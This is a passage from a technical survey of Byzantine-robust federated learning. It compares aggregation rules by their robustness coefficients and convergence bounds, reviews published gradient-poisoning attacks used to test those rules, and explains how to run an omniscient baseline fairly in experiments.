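| Trimmed mean | f/(n−2f) · (1 + f/(n−2f)) | 0.44 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 | 1 |
| Geometric median | (1 + f/(n−2f))² | 1.78 | 7.11 | 1.67 to 7.11 |
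| Krum | 1 + f/(n−2f) | 1.33 | 8 | 1.67 to 7.77 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 8 vectors | – | – | 4.43 | 1.33 to 4.43 |

The main text of *Fixing by Mixing* gives the formulas without constants, and its appendix supplies the missing factors of 6 for the trimmed mean and Krum and 4 for the two medians. Xu and colleagues quote these constants for three of the rules. Krum looks better than the geometric median without the constants (1.33 against 1.78) but worse with them (8 against 7.11). Neither comparison shows which rule is better, because each number is only what a particular proof could guarantee.

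Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, therefore define the coefficient of a rule as the smallest κ that works, meaning the worst ratio of squared error to honest variance over all inputs. They show that some constants that earlier work had called tight are loose. Their upper bound for Krum is 7.77, and they give the first bounds for Multi-Krum, which practitioners usually prefer to Krum. (Their theorem prints the upper bound with the inequality sign reversed.)

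For the trimmed mean, a short argument gives the exact value. Take one coordinate and sort the eight honest values as h₁ ≤ … ≤ h₈. Raising a Byzantine value never lowers the trimmed mean, so the output is highest when both Byzantine values lie above all the honest ones. The server then discards them along with h₁ and h₂, and outputs the mean U of the other six honest values. If L is the mean of h₁ and h₂, the honest mean is (2L + 6U)/8, so the error is (U − L)/4. The honest variance is at least 3(U − L)²/16, which is what it would be if each group of values coincided with its own mean. Hence

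$$\frac{\text{squared error}}{V_H}\;\le\;\frac{(U-L)^2/16}{3(U-L)^2/16}=\frac13.$$

The same argument covers Byzantine values below the honest ones, and *Fixing by Mixing* proves that a bound on every coordinate also holds for the whole vector. For general n and f, these steps show that a trimmed mean that knows f has κ = f/(n − 2f). No rule can have a smaller κ, so this trimmed mean is optimal by this criterion. The published constant of 2.67 is eight times its actual coefficient.

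The same method bounds κ for the coordinate-wise median. When both Byzantine values are above the honest ones, the output is the average of h₅ and h₆, which is at most the mean of the upper four honest values. If D is the difference between the means of the upper and lower four, the error is at most D/2 and the variance is at least D²/4, so κ is at most 1. An example in *Fixing by Mixing* attains this value. Four honest clients send −1, and the other four and both Byzantine clients send +1. The median is then 1, while the honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is 1.

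Krum does worse. Suppose five honest clients send 0, three honest clients send 1, and both Byzantine clients send 1. All ten scores are equal. If one of the zeros moves to −0.01, the scores of the zeros rise slightly. The scores of the ones stay the same, because each includes distances to only the three nearest zeros, so Krum outputs 1. The honest mean is about 0.375 and the honest variance about 0.234, so the ratio is about 1.67, higher than the lower bound of 1 that Bareilles and colleagues prove. The geometric median reaches the same ratio if two of the zeros move slightly apart in a second dimension.

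In the worst case, the trimmed mean is better than the coordinate-wise median, and both are better than the other three rules. Experiments don't always follow this order. *Fixing by Mixing* trained a classifier on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them Byzantine, whose data had very different mixtures of classes. Under the most damaging of five attacks, the geometric median reached 57.9% accuracy, the trimmed mean 27.5%, the coordinate-wise median 19.5% and Krum 10.2%. Yet for these n and f, the trimmed mean has κ = 0.44, while the geometric median's κ is at least 1.6. A low κ rules out large errors relative to the honest variance, but it doesn't predict which rule will do best against the attacks actually used.

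### Why clipping with a fixed radius has no finite κ

Centred clipping starts from a guess v of the honest mean and limits how far any client can pull the result away from it:

$$\mathrm{AGG}=v+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n (x_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|x_i-v\|}\right).$$

The rule counts a client's vector in full if it is within distance τ of the guess v, and otherwise treats it as though it were at distance τ. Xu and colleagues show why this rule has no finite κ if τ is fixed. Let v = 0 and τ = 1, and suppose eight honest clients send 0 and two Byzantine clients send 0.5. All ten vectors are within the radius, so the rule outputs their plain mean, 0.1. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is zero, so no finite κ can bound the error. Repeating the step from 0.1 gives 0.1 again.

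The problem remains when the honest clients disagree slightly. If four of them send 0.01 and four send −0.01, the output is still 0.1 and the squared error is 100 times the honest variance. This ratio grows without limit as the honest clients agree more closely. A radius that shrinks with their disagreement would avoid this, but the server would have to estimate that disagreement from vectors that include the Byzantine ones.

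Clipping limits the damage even though its κ is infinite. With these settings, each Byzantine client can add at most τ/n = 0.1 to the output of one clipping step, however large a value it sends. Clipping's guarantee is an absolute distance that depends on τ, which κ doesn't measure. In the test by Karimireddy and colleagues with 20 honest clients holding different classes, clipping matched the plain mean's accuracy of 98.8%, while the rules with finite κ fell below 90%.

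### The worst case and a single round

On the gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and −6, the trimmed mean outputs 0.933, while the honest mean is 1.0. The squared error is 0.0044 and the variance of the honest gradients is 0.02, which gives a ratio of 0.22. The smallest possible κ for five clients, one of them Byzantine, is 0.33. The ratio in this example can be lower because κ is the worst ratio over all inputs and all possible honest sets.

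With the same five numbers, the ratio is much closer to the worst case if the client that sent 1.2 is the Byzantine one. The server's output is the same as before, but the honest mean is now −0.8, so the squared error is 3.004. The honest variance is 9.02, which gives a ratio of 0.333.

Experimenters know which workers are honest, so they can record this ratio in every round. As Bareilles and colleagues point out, the ratio for any input is a lower bound on the rule's coefficient κ. A recorded ratio of 5 would prove that κ is at least 5. A thousand rounds with ratios below 0.2 would show that the rule coped with that attack on that data, but not that κ is below 0.2.

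### From one round to a trained model

The training guarantee of *Fixing by Mixing*, which the previous section quoted, applies when the honest clients send full-data gradients and F_H is L-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. After T rounds with learning rate 1/L, the theorem states that the returned model ŵ satisfies

$$\|\nabla F_H(\hat w)\|^2\;\le\;4\kappa G^2+\frac{4L\,(F_H(w_0)-F^*)}{T},$$

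where F* is the lowest value of F_H. The argument behind such a bound is short. Let g be the gradient of F_H in some round and R the server's aggregate. Smoothness gives

$$F_H(w_{t+1})\;\le\;F_H(w_t)-\frac{1}{2L}\|g\|^2+\frac{1}{2L}\|R-g\|^2.$$

The loss is certain to fall in any round in which the gradient is longer than the aggregation error. With full-data gradients, g is the honest mean, so the squared error is at most κG². Over the whole run, the loss can fall by no more than F_H(w₀) − F*. Adding up the rounds therefore gives

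$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\nabla F_H(w_t)\|^2\;\le\;\kappa G^2+\frac{2L\,(F_H(w_0)-F^*)}{T}.$$

When κ = 0, only the last term remains. This is the usual bound for gradient descent, and it vanishes as T grows. If κ > 0, the κG² term does not shrink with more training.

This bound on the average has κG² where the theorem has 4κG², which narrows the range that the previous section left open. With the trimmed mean's κ of f/(n − 2f), the guarantee is four times the general lower bound on training error instead of sixteen times. It also equals the lower bound for rules with a finite κ, so no such rule can have a better worst-case guarantee than a trimmed mean that knows f.

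The bound holds in expectation for a model drawn at random from the run. In the theorem, however, the server has no access to ∇F_H and instead returns the model from the round with the shortest aggregate. The constant of 4 is too small for this choice. In one counterexample, two honest clients have losses ½w² + w and ½w² − w, a third client is Byzantine, and the server uses the median, so κ, G and L are all 1. Training starts at w = 2.9, where the honest gradients are 3.9 and 1.9. The Byzantine client sends 0, so the median is 1.9 and the model moves to 1. The honest gradients there are 2 and 0. The Byzantine client sends 10, so the median is 2 and the model moves to −1. There the client sends −10, which moves the model back to 1, and the model keeps alternating between these two points. The shortest aggregate is the 1.9 from the first round, so the server returns w = 2.9, where the squared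 gradient is 8.41. The theorem's bound after 100 rounds is 4.17. The squared gradient averaged over the run is 1.07, within its bound of 1.08.

In general, the shortest aggregate can be as long as 2√κ·G, and the gradient it estimates can be longer by √κ·G, so the correct constant for this choice is 9. Returning a randomly chosen model avoids the problem, as *Fixing by Mixing* does in its theorem for mini-batch gradients.

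All these bounds assume that G² limits the heterogeneity at every w, which fails if the honest gradients move further apart as the model moves away from its minimum. Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, use a wider assumption, in which the limit is G² + B²‖∇F_H(w)‖². Putting this into the argument above replaces κG² by κG²/(1 − κB²), provided that κB² is below 1. For the trimmed mean this gives

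$$\frac{f\,G^2}{n-(2+B^2)f}.$$

With ten clients, two of them Byzantine, and B² = 1, the remaining error rises from 0.33G² to 0.5G². At B² = 3 the guarantee disappears, although only a fifth of the clients are Byzantine. The training method that Gupta and colleagues propose, which also compresses the gradients, has a stricter requirement that κB² be at most 1/7.

### Sampling noise and the cost of not knowing who is honest

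With mini-batches, even the omniscient rule misses the full-data gradient. One can split a robust rule's error accordingly:

$$R-\nabla F_H=\big(\bar g_H-\nabla F_H\big)+\big(R-\bar g_H\big).$$

The omniscient rule has the error in the first bracket too, with an expected square of σ²/(n − f). The other bracket is the distance from the honest mean, which exists only because the server does not know H. Its expected square is at most

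$$\kappa\left(G^2+\Big(1-\frac{1}{n-f}\Big)\sigma^2\right),$$

because sampling noise adds to the variance of the honest vectors and gives the Byzantine clients more room to hide.

With n = 10, f = 2, G² = 0.2 and σ² = 0.8, the shared part is 0.8/8 = 0.1. For the trimmed mean, with κ = 1/3, the added part is at most (0.2 + 0.7)/3 = 0.3. Doubling the mini-batch halves σ², which reduces the shared part to 0.05 and the bound on the added part to about 0.18. At full batch the shared part is zero, but the added part can still be as large as about 0.07 because of heterogeneity.

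The parts may not add up to the total error, because the two deviations can be correlated. If they always point in the same direction, the total error in the first case reaches (√0.1 + √0.3)² ≈ 0.75. If they point in opposite directions, they partly cancel.

Over many rounds, the two parts behave differently. With a learning rate γ of at most 1/(4L) and no momentum, Xu and colleagues bound the average expected squared gradient by

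$$\frac{4(F_H(w_0)-F^*)}{\gamma T}+4L\gamma\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{n-f}+\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)\right)+2\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2).$$

The shared part appears only in the term that the learning rate multiplies, so smaller steps and more rounds can make its contribution arbitrarily small. Sampling errors of the honest mean point in random directions and largely cancel. The last term doesn't depend on the learning rate because Byzantine clients can push the output in the same direction in every round. That term contains σ² as well as G², so an error floor remains even when all clients hold identical data.

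Momentum on the clients' side removes the noise from this floor. Each client sends a running average of its recent gradients, which fluctuates less than a single gradient. For this method, *Fixing by Mixing* proves a bound in which only 36κG² remains in the long run, and the main noise term is proportional to

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt T}\sqrt{6\kappa+\frac{1}{n-f}}.$$

The 1/(n − f) term is again the omniscient rule's share. With ten clients and κ = 1/3, the sum under the root is 2.125, against 0.125 when κ = 0, so it takes 17 times as many rounds to bring the noise term in the bound down to the same level. The factor of 17 compares two guarantees, and a real attack may add far fewer rounds.

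A simulation can measure both parts directly, using a procedure that Xu and colleagues describe for estimating the constants of a cone condition. They stop training at a checkpoint, compute the honest clients' full-data gradient, and replay the same round many times with fresh mini-batches and newly generated Byzantine vectors. The average squared distance from the honest mean to the full-data gradient estimates the shared part, and the average squared distance from the rule's output to the honest mean estimates the added part. With 300 honest clients, mini-batches of 50 and 64 replays, one checkpoint takes as much computation as 16 passes over MNIST.

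## Choosing the attacks under which to test

Every such measurement depends on what the simulated Byzantine clients send, so a small gap may mean that the rule is good or only that the attack was weak. *Exploit Gradient Skewness to Circumvent Byzantine Defenses for Federated Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested seven rules under seven attacks. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum reached 59.4% accuracy under the mildest attack and 42.9% under the most damaging one. The ranking of the rules also depended on the attack. Multi-Krum beat the coordinate-wise median by 57.9% to 49.2% under one attack and lost by 47.6% to 51.7% under another, so either rule could have looked better in a test with a single attack.

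Running the plain mean under the same attack takes little compute and shows whether the attack is a useful test. If the plain mean also stays close to the omniscient rule, we cannot use results under that attack to tell a robust rule from no defence.

### Displacements from the honest mean

To push the server's update off course, an attacker first needs to know where it would go without interference. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, write the attacker's problem as

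$$\max_{b}\;\big\|\mathrm{AGG}(\text{honest gradients and } f \text{ copies of } b)-\bar g_H\big\|.$$

The attacker thus maximises the one-round gap, which the defender wants to keep small. Most standard attacks are simpler and add a fixed kind of displacement to the honest mean. The table shows these attacks on the honest gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2. Its last column is for a simple outlier filter, which averages the gradients within 0.5 of the median.

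| Attack | Byzantine client sends | Plain mean | Trimmed mean | Outlier filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inner product, factor 6 | −6 | −0.4 | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| Inner product, factor 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.78 | 0.933 | 1.0 |
| A little is enough, one standard deviation | 0.859 | 0.972 | 0.953 | 0.972 |
| Min-max and min-sum | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.933 | 0.96 |
| Mimicry of the client with 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.04 | 1.067 | 1.04 |
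| Sensitivity-curve maximisation | depends on the rule | no limit | 0.933 | 0.9 |

The filter looks perfect under both inner-product attacks and does worst under the attack that takes its cut-off into account. (The median outputs 1.0 in every row, because two honest clients agree exactly.)

### Reversing the direction

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, argue that a bounded distance from the true gradient is not enough, because the loss falls only if the update also points the right way. In their inner-product attack, every Byzantine client sends −ε times the honest mean. The value −6 in the running example is this attack with ε = 6. The plain mean then becomes

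$$\frac{(n-f)-f\varepsilon}{n}\,\bar g_H,$$

which, as Yue, Jin and colleagues (2024) show in *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, reverses once ε exceeds (n − f)/f. With five clients, one of them Byzantine, that threshold is 4.

Papers define the factor differently. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, multiplies the sum of the honest gradients instead of their mean, so its factor of 1.5 is equivalent to a factor of 6 here. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) uses 1.1 for what Xie and colleagues write as 0.1.

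A large factor tests whether a rule can remove outliers. In the running example, a rule that stays within the honest range cannot output a negative number, because all four honest gradients are positive. But near a minimum, honest gradients often disagree in sign. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with mean 0.1, and the Byzantine values are −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, so the model moves the wrong way. For the median with n = 2f + 1, they prove that Byzantine clients can reverse the expected direction once every coordinate of the gradient is smaller in magnitude than s/√(n − f − 1), where s is the standard deviation of one client's sampling error in a coordinate. With 25 clients, 12 of them Byzantine, this threshold is about 0.29s.

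Krum is vulnerable to small factors instead. With 25 clients, 11 of them Byzantine, Krum scores each vector by its distances to its 12 nearest neighbours. A Byzantine vector has ten identical copies at distance zero, so only two of its distances add to its score, while all 12 do for an honest gradient. If the factor is small and the honest gradients are noisy, the Byzantine vector is close enough to them to have the lowest score, and Krum returns a small step in the wrong direction.

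### Small shifts that add up

In the attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), the Byzantine clients send the honest mean shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate. The shifted vector lies among the honest gradients, so a filter has no basis for removing it. The attack therefore tests how large a shift an attacker can hide within the variance of the honest gradients.

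In the running example, an attacker who shifts by one standard deviation sends 0.859, which moves the trimmed mean only to 0.953. Sending −6 moves it further, so the smaller shift can do serious harm only if the attacker repeats it in the same direction. Suppose the honest loss is the nearly flat ½cw² with c = 0.01, and the honest gradients keep the same spread around their mean. The trimmed mean then falls short of the honest mean by 0.047 in every round, and the model settles where the honest mean equals 0.047, at w = 0.047/0.01 = 4.7. If the attacker instead chose the direction by a coin toss in each round, the shifts would largely cancel. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model would typically stay within about 0.1 of the minimum.

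The one-round gap is 0.047 in both cases. An experimenter who records only the distance from the honest mean, and not the direction, cannot see this difference, so a comparison also needs the trained model. Karimireddy and colleagues call this attack and the inner-product attack time-coupled because they add a small, consistent bias that accumulates.

Baruch and colleagues measured the accumulated harm by shifting the parameters of all clients, with no defence at the server. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 59.6% without a shift to 28.4% at half a standard deviation and 20.9% at one. On MNIST, a shift of one standard deviation lowered accuracy by only about 14 points. When a fifth of the clients sent the one-standard-deviation shift on CIFAR-10, Krum lost 66% of its accuracy, a variant of the trimmed mean 45% and the plain mean 28%. The plain mean did best because it diluted the shift with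 the honest clients' values. Client-side momentum is one countermeasure, since it reduces the spread among honest gradients that makes the attack hard to detect.

Results for this attack are hard to interpret without the value of z. Baruch and colleagues choose z so that enough honest clients lie beyond the shifted value to make it the median. Their formula gives 1.75 for 50 clients, 24 of them Byzantine, while the version that Zhang and colleagues print gives 1.43. For ten clients, two of them Byzantine, the second version gives z = 0, so the attackers send the honest mean. In their MNIST comparison of defences, Baruch and colleagues used z = 1.5, although their own formula gives about 0.6 for 51 clients, 12 of them Byzantine.

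The min-max and min-sum attacks, which Liu and colleagues credit to Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), choose the size of the shift automatically. The attacker fixes a direction, for example against the honest mean, and moves as far as a limit on distances allows. Under min-max, the Byzantine vector may be no further from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients are from each other. Under min-sum, its summed squared distance to the honest gradients may not exceed that of the most remote honest client. Because

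$$\sum_{i\in H}\|b-g_i\|^2=|H|\,\|b-\bar g_H\|^2+\sum_{i\in H}\|g_i-\bar g_H\|^2,$$

min-sum puts the Byzantine vector exactly as far from the honest mean as the most remote honest gradient. Both attacks send 0.8 in the example. This lowers the trimmed mean to 0.933, as much as −6 does, and leaves Krum with a tie between 0.8 and 1.0.

Like "a little is enough", both attacks exploit the variance of the honest gradients, but they don't need a hand-picked z, and they adapt as the honest gradients move closer together. However, they optimise only against the distance limit, so they are not guaranteed to do the most damage. In the CIFAR-10 test by Liu and colleagues, min-max did the least damage to Multi-Krum of the seven attacks.

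### Copying an honest client

In the mimic attack of Karimireddy and colleagues, every Byzantine client copies the gradient of the same honest client in each round, so no filter can distinguish the copies from the original. The attack gives one client's data too much weight, which does little harm if all clients hold similar data but can do much more if the data are heterogeneous. In the earlier worst case for the coordinate-wise median, where ten clients send −1 or +1, the two Byzantine clients are in effect mimics. They pull the median from 0 to 1, but the plain mean only to 0.2.

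Karimireddy and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST with 25 clients, 5 of them Byzantine:

| Rule | Similar data | Heterogeneous data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 93.2% | 92.7% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 90.8% | 64.3% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% |

A mimicry result on similar data therefore says almost nothing about robustness to heterogeneity.

Liu and colleagues exploit heterogeneity further with an attack called STRIKE. They observed that honest gradients often form a dense cluster away from their mean. STRIKE selects the n − 2f honest gradients furthest from the mean in the direction of the median, and places the f Byzantine vectors among them. Together these n − f vectors look like the honest group, while the f remaining honest clients look like outliers. On ImageNet-12, an image dataset, Multi-Krum reached 27.2% accuracy under STRIKE, but at least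 52.7% under each of the six older attacks.

### Fitting the attack to the rule

The sensitivity curve, a tool that the statistician John Tukey proposed, shows how far an added value moves an estimator. Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, turn it into an attack. For a given rule, they search for the Byzantine vector b, sent by all f attackers, that maximises the length of

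$$n\,\big(\mathrm{AGG}(\text{honest gradients and } f \text{ copies of } b)-\mathrm{AGG}(\text{honest gradients})\big).$$

For the plain mean, the curve rises without limit, so the best attack is a huge value. For the outlier filter in the example, the curve peaks at the cut-off, so the attacker sends 0.5 and moves the output to 0.9. The attack tests a rule where its method for removing outliers is weakest. It maximizes the distance from the rule's output on the honest gradients alone. That output can differ from the honest mean, so the attack does not always produce the largest gap between the rule's output and the honest mean.

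Several vectors often produce the maximum displacement. In the example, 1.5 moves the filter's output up as far as 0.5 moves it down, so an attacker who alternated between them would achieve little. Schroth and colleagues therefore add a version that requires each round's displacement to point in nearly the same direction as the last. This aligned version also tests how displacements accumulate over rounds.

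### What the attacker knows

In most simulations of these attacks, the Byzantine clients see every honest gradient, but they do not always need to. If all clients draw their data from one source, the Byzantine clients can estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest gradients from their own data, and Baruch and colleagues present their attack as needing nothing more. With 12 Byzantine clients, the estimated mean is off by about 0.29 standard deviations per coordinate. Sensitivity-curve maximisation also requires the attacker to know the aggregation rule.

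Shejwalkar and colleagues object that access to all clients' data is impractical in deployed systems. They also consider the usual share of Byzantine clients, 20% to 50%, far too high, since a quarter of the users of Gboard, Google's keyboard app, would be about 250 million devices. They put the practical limit at 0.1% of clients for attackers who can only corrupt data, and 0.01% for attackers who control what a device sends. They call even the plain mean highly robust at these rates, but by their own figures, attackers who control what a device sends lowered its accuracy on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, from 83.4% to 73.4%.

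A worst-case guarantee should be tested against a worst-case attacker, because a bound with coefficient κ covers every possible Byzantine vector and a less informed attacker leaves part of that claim untested. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, accept that attackers rarely have full knowledge in practice, but assume it to estimate an upper bound on the threat. Attackers may also get around secrecy. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, describe an attacker who compromises a few clients, trains a generative model on their data, and uses the synthetic data to craft the attack.

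The objection is convincing against tests used to predict the accuracy of a particular deployed system, but much weaker against tests that compare rules by their guarantees. The share of Byzantine clients is a separate question from what the attacker knows, since an experimenter can give the attacker full knowledge and still set f/n to 0.001.

### A minimum set

No single attack is strongest everywhere. In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which covers 15 attacks and 17 defences, the most damaging attacks among those that manipulate updates directly differed by dataset. On MNIST they were "a little is enough", the inner-product attack and min-sum. On CIFAR-10 they were Gaussian noise, the attack of Fang and colleagues, and sign flipping, in which Byzantine clients reverse their own gradients. A credible comparison should report each rule's worst result across at least the following attacks,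 because a real attacker can choose among them.

- Gaussian noise with a large variance requires no knowledge of other clients, and a rule that fails under it cannot handle even a malfunction.
- The inner-product attack with a factor above (n − f)/f reverses the plain mean, which confirms that the attack works, and tests the removal of outliers.
- The same attack with a small factor, such as 0.1, exposes rules that favour tight clusters, as Krum does.
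- "A little is enough", with a stated z and the same direction throughout training, tests whether small errors accumulate.
- Min-max or min-sum tests the same weakness to variance without letting the experimenter choose a convenient z.
- Mimicry of one fixed client on heterogeneous data tests whether the rule neglects honest clients who differ from the rest. Label poisoning is a useful addition on such data, although the plain mean often copes well with it.
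- Aligned sensitivity-curve maximisation, fitted to each rule separately, guards against rules whose designers tuned them to the other attacks on this list.

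## Running the omniscient baseline in an experiment

Once the experimenter has chosen the attacks, the omniscient rule is the easiest to run, because whoever writes the simulator decides which clients are honest. Mistakes arise in comparing other rules with it. Papers use three different averages as the reference, and a mismatch in a setting such as momentum can change accuracy more than switching rules would.

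### One round in the simulator

The experimenter fixes H before training starts and gives it to the attack and the logging code, but not to the aggregation rule. Each round has the following steps.

```
for t = 1, ..., T:
    P = clients that take part in round t
    for each honest client i in P:
        g[i] = message of client i at w     # fresh mini-batch
    b = attack(g, AGG)                      # one vector per Byzantine client in P
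    R = AGG(all vectors in g and b, in random order)
    m = mean of g
    V = mean of ||g[i] - m||^2
    log ||R - m||^2, V, angle(R, m), ||R|| / ||m||
    w = w - lr * R                          # omniscient run: w = w - lr * m
```

R and m must come from the same messages. If the simulator drew new mini-batches to compute m, even the omniscient rule would appear to have a nonzero error. With eight honest clients and a sampling variance of 1 per client, the expected squared distance between two independent honest means is 2/8 = 0.25.

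The random order matters for rules that break ties by position. Several attacks from the previous section leave Krum with tied scores. If the simulator always lists the honest vectors first, an implementation that takes the first minimum will choose an honest one every time.

A code example in *ByzFL* can illustrate the log. Three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), a Byzantine client sends a vector with the signs reversed, and the trimmed mean with f = 1 outputs (2.5, 3.5, 4.5). The honest mean is (4, 5, 6), so the squared distance is 6.75. The honest variance is 18, which gives a ratio of 0.375. The output points only 3.9 degrees away from the honest mean but has 71% of its length. Most of the error in this round therefore comes from a step that is too short, which one could not tell from the distance alone.

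The ratio also helps find bugs. A trimmed mean that knows f can never exceed f/(n − 2f), which is 0.5 here, so a higher value in the log means the code is wrong. The squared distance and V are best stored separately, because V is close to zero when the honest clients nearly agree, and a few such rounds can dominate an average of ratios.

### The rule's own trajectory and a separate run

In the last line of the loop, the server can step along either R or m. If it steps along R, the log records the robust rule's error in each round, at the models that rule produces. If it steps along m, the loop trains the omniscient model, and the experimenter compares its final loss or accuracy with that of a model trained with the robust rule.

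The first design measures when errors occur and how large they are, but not their effect on the model. As the previous section showed, two attacks can produce the same distance in every round while only one does lasting harm. A second weakness is that the logged honest gradients depend on where the rule has taken the model. Suppose two honest clients have the gradients 0.5w and 1.5w. At w = 1, their variance is 0.25, and an error of 0.1 gives a ratio of squared error to variance of 0.04. At w = 100, their variance is 2,500, and an error of 10 gives the same ratio, although the model is far from the minimum at 0.

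In *Blades*, a benchmark suite for Byzantine-robust federated learning, Li, Ngai and colleagues (2022) tested six robust rules on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Four failed when 10% of the clients sent random noise. The honest clients' gradients had exploded, and gradient clipping with batch normalisation made training stable again. In such a run, the honest variance grows with the gradients, so the logged ratio can stay small while the loss rises.

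A separate run measures the damage to the model directly. It also requires little extra computation, because the omniscient rule ignores the Byzantine vectors and its result doesn't depend on the attack. Testing five robust rules against seven attacks with five seeds takes 175 runs, and the omniscient baseline adds only five, provided H and the learning rate stay the same.

However, the separate run yields only one number at the end, which does not show which rounds caused the gap between the two models. The models also move apart during training, so their gradients differ, and part of the final gap may be ordinary variation between runs. On an easy task, both can reach the same accuracy even if the robust rule made large errors during training.

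The two designs complement each other, and a third kind of run can connect them. In this run, the experimenter continues training from a checkpoint of the robust run, using the omniscient rule. If accuracy recovers within a few rounds, the attack was mainly impeding training. If it doesn't, the attack has moved the model to a region that it can't leave quickly even with honest gradients.

### Three averages that papers use as the baseline

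The omniscient rule averages the gradients of the n − f honest clients. Some papers instead use the attack-free mean, which averages the gradients of all n clients in a run where every client is honest. Others report only the undefended mean, which averages all n vectors during the attack.

We assume that n = 10, f = 2, and all honest clients have the same true gradient, of length 1, and a sampling variance of 1. In the last row, the two Byzantine clients send the negative of the honest mean.

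| Baseline | Vectors in the average | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient rule | 8 honest | 0.125 |
| Attack-free mean | 10 honest | 0.100 |
| Undefended mean | 8 honest, 2 Byzantine | 0.205 |

The attack-free mean has the smallest error because it uses two more honest samples. Its error is f/(n(n − f)) lower than the omniscient rule's, or 0.025 here, and no aggregation rule can recover this difference because the two Byzantine clients never send their honest gradients. Suppose a robust rule has an error of 0.2. Its gap is 0.075 against the omniscient rule and 0.100, a third larger, against the attack-free mean.

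With heterogeneous data, training with the attack-free mean also minimizes a different objective, because it includes the losses of the clients that are Byzantine in the other runs. If those clients hold the only images of some class, the attack-free model learns that class but the omniscient model can't. The attack-free mean is therefore the right baseline for a hospital network that wants to know the total damage from an attack, while the omniscient mean is the right one for judging the aggregation rule.

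The previous section used the undefended mean to check that an attack is a useful test. Comparing a defence with this mean also shows how much harm the defence prevents, but a rule that beats the mean by 30 points may still be 20 points short of the omniscient rule.

The gap to the attack-free mean is easy to confuse with the gap to the omniscient baseline. In the earlier CIFAR-10 figures from *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, the plain mean reaches 65.6% without Byzantine clients, and the trimmed mean reaches 54.6% with four of them. This 11-point difference is a gap to the attack-free mean. An omniscient run would average only the other 12 clients and might well fall below 65.6% itself, so the two figures don't separate the accuracy lost to missing data from the accuracy lost to not knowing who is honest.

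### Settings that must match

The robust run and the omniscient run should differ only in the aggregation rule. In practice, the following settings need attention.

- The seeds must give both runs the same initial model and the same honest mini-batches. One shared random generator is not enough, because an attack that draws random numbers changes every later draw. Each client should have its own generator.
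- The data split and the choice of Byzantine clients must be the same. When f varies, it helps to nest the choices, so that the clients that are Byzantine at f = 2 are also Byzantine at f = 3. Xhemrishi and colleagues did this on ISIC2019, a heterogeneous dataset of skin images, because the results depended strongly on which clients were malicious.
- The same clients must take part in the same rounds.
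- Momentum must be in the same place. Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 while 20% of the clients ran "a little is enough". The trimmed mean reached 66.7% without momentum, 41.3% with momentum at the server and 81.7% with momentum at the clients.
- Clipping belongs to the message if the clients do it and to the rule if the server does it. Clients that clip for privacy should also clip in the omniscient run. If the server clips before aggregating, the honest mean should use the unclipped messages. Otherwise the comparison hides the bias from clipping. With the honest gradients 0.8, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.2, clipping at 1.0 lowers their mean from 1.0 to 0.95.
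- The number of local steps must match, along with the step size that the clients use for them.
- The weights must match, whether equal or by data size.
- Both runs need the same budget. The method of Parsa and colleagues uses two communication rounds per training step, so they compare methods at equal numbers of communication rounds.

Running the omniscient rule and the plain mean with f = 0 and matched seeds catches many mistakes in this list, because the two are then the same algorithm and must give identical results. In one of the ISIC2019 experiments by Xhemrishi and colleagues, the two reached 63.79% and 63.29% with no malicious clients, in a single run each, so a half-point difference in that experiment is not evidence that one rule is better than another.

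Local steps change the attack as well as the honest updates. In the experiments of Li and colleagues on Fashion MNIST, sign flipping did little damage with one step per round, even when 30% of the clients used it. With 20 local steps, it disrupted four of the six rules when only 15% of the clients used it. A Byzantine client that reverses its gradient at every local step performs gradient ascent before it reports. The two set-ups also had different learning rates, so the local steps may not explain the whole difference.

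More local steps can also help a robust rule. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, prove that the lasting error from Byzantine clients is at most of order κ(σ²/K + G²), where K is the number of local steps. An honest update is roughly an average of K gradients, so it has less sampling noise that could hide an attack. The result requires small client steps, and in their experiments the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/K. An experimenter who raises K without reducing the step size also changes how far clients can move in each round.

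A subtler mismatch arises when the baseline and the robust method weight clients differently. Parsa and colleagues observe that robust methods usually give equal weights to the clients they keep, and propose learning the weights during training instead. If such a method outperforms an equal-weight omniscient rule, the reason may be the learned weights rather than better detection of Byzantine clients. A second omniscient run that learns its weights over the honest clients alone would separate the two effects. A robust rule may also ignore reported data sizes, because a Byzantine client can lie about how much data it has. Its gap to a size-weighted baseline then includes any performance lost by ignoring the sizes.

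### Whether to tune the learning rate for each rule

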